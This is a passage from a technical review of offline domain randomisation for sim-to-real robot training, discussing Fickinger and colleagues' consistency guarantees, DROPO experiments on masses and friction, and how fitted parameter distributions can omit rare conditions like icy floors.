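Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, provided the theory for such methods. This was an early version of their paper on statistical guarantees, mentioned in the section on theory. They fit a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to *N* recorded transitions, each consisting of a state *s*, an action *a* and the next state *s*′:

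$$(\hat\mu,\hat\Sigma)=\arg\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[p_\xi(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\big]$$

Here *p*_ξ is the probability (or density) of the recorded next state in the simulator with parameters ξ.

They prove that this procedure is consistent, meaning that as *N* grows, the mean approaches the real parameters ξ\* and the spread approaches zero. Under the basic theorem, the probability of an error above any fixed size goes to zero. With an additional smoothness condition, the estimates converge to the real parameters with probability one.

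With enough data, the fitted distribution therefore gives the real level, or any fixed neighbourhood around it, a probability of at least α, for any α below 1. By Chen and colleagues' argument, the gap is then at most *C*/α, instead of *MC* for *M* equally likely levels. In the example with ten levers, where *C* is 9, the bound falls from 90 points to 18 at α = 0.5. For large *M*, the bounds improve by a factor of *M*, from order *M*³ to *M*² when the levels differ clearly and from √*M*³ to √*M* when they may not. Fickinger and colleagues' 2026 revision omits this comparison, but the step from the lemma to *C*/α is sound.

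Only one side of the comparison has real data, so it isn't evidence that randomisation itself helps. A specialist for the real level has an average regret of at most (1 − α)*H* under the fitted distribution, where *H* is the highest possible return. The trained policy's average regret can't be higher than that, so its gap is at most (1 − α)*H*/α. This bound goes to zero as α approaches 1, so with unlimited data the agent could simply train on the estimated parameters. The proofs also don't specify how much data is enough.

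They rest on several assumptions:

- The real system is one fixed level that the simulator can represent.
- The recorded transitions are independent draws from it.
- Every distribution that the program considers gives each recorded transition at least some minimum probability. A weaker condition is enough for the basic theorem.
- No other distribution predicts the same behaviour as the real parameters.

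The last assumption fails if the recordings contain no information about a parameter. Tiboni and colleagues note, for example, that nobody can infer the friction of an object that never moves. Several distributions may then fit equally well, and more recordings of the same kind won't help distinguish them.

Fickinger and colleagues also consider a real system that the simulator can't represent exactly. Let Δ be the largest difference (in total variation) between real and fitted next-state probabilities over all states and actions. For an episode of *H* steps, their proof shows that the real gap is at most the gap in the fitted simulator plus 2*H*²Δ, although the theorem states 4*H*²Δ. At 1,000 steps, the proof's bound is informative only if Δ is below 1 in 2,000. Δ includes states and actions missing from the recordings, so good predictions on a dry floor don't ensure that Δ is small when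 ice is also possible. The theorem also assumes that the simulator redraws its parameters at every step, whereas domain randomisation usually draws them once per episode.

The researchers added a bonus to DROPO for wider distributions, to prevent the distribution from collapsing too early. On a simulated lifting task with four unknown masses, this reduced the error in the estimated masses from 6.2 to 1.4 kilograms with 20 recordings, and from 3.4 to 2.3 with 40. This is weak evidence because the true masses were exactly in the middle of the search ranges, so a program that ignored the recordings and always guessed the middle would have had no error. The experiment also didn't test whether a robot trained on the fitted distributions performs better.

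### What the recordings leave out

A fitted distribution can only reflect conditions that affected the recordings. Conditions that are rare in use, such as ice, may be missing, as with DIVA's deployment samples. Operators may also keep a robot away from ice because it might fall. Recording the robot more often on the same days adds transitions but no new weather. Similarly, the 13-second recording of the box contains many transitions, all from one box on one table.

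If all the recordings come from dry floors, the consistency theorem implies that more data will concentrate the training distribution more closely on dry floors, which is the wrong outcome for a robot that must also work on ice. The theorem's main assumption is that there is one true friction level, which is false for a robot that works on both dry and icy floors. DROPO can represent some variation, and in one simulated test it recovered the spread of masses that changed during the recordings. But a normal distribution is a poor fit for floors that are nearly always dry and occasionally icy.

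In DROPO's simulated pushing task, the true sideways friction had a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The recordings showed the box moving mainly forwards, so they contained little information about sideways friction, and DROPO estimated a mean of 0.603 and a standard deviation of 0.033. It cuts off its distributions at two standard deviations, so training included only values between about 0.54 and 0.67, a range that contains about 16% of the true distribution. The policies still performed almost as well as those trained on the true distribution, but the missing values could do much more harm to a robot that has to avoid slipping sideways.

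Adding spread around the estimate is an inefficient way to include icy floors in training again. If dry floors have a friction of 0.8 and ice has 0.1, a normal distribution centred on 0.8 and cut off at two standard deviations needs a standard deviation of 0.35 to reach ice. Training would then include values up to 1.5, and icy floors would still be rare. A fixed bonus for spread also has less effect as recordings are added, because the sum that measures the fit grows and the bonus does not.

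A better precaution is to draw most levels from the fitted distribution and a fixed share from a distribution that targets conditions the recordings may lack. For example, reserving 10% of training for slippery floors would guarantee that share whatever the recordings contained. If 20% of training came from the original generator instead, where the rare region makes up 0.1% of levels, the region's share would fall to 0.02%. Neither Tiboni and colleagues nor Fickinger and colleagues tested a mixture of fitted and targeted levels.

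Engineers can also collect recordings that reveal the uncertain parameters, for example by pushing the box sideways or letting a robot slip while a harness holds it. The recordings needn't show the task, since DROPO uses them only to fit the simulator. After fitting, the engineer has to repeat the tests for each region, including regions that the new training distribution no longer produces. If the fit has removed icy floors, for example, random tests from the new distribution will never include one.
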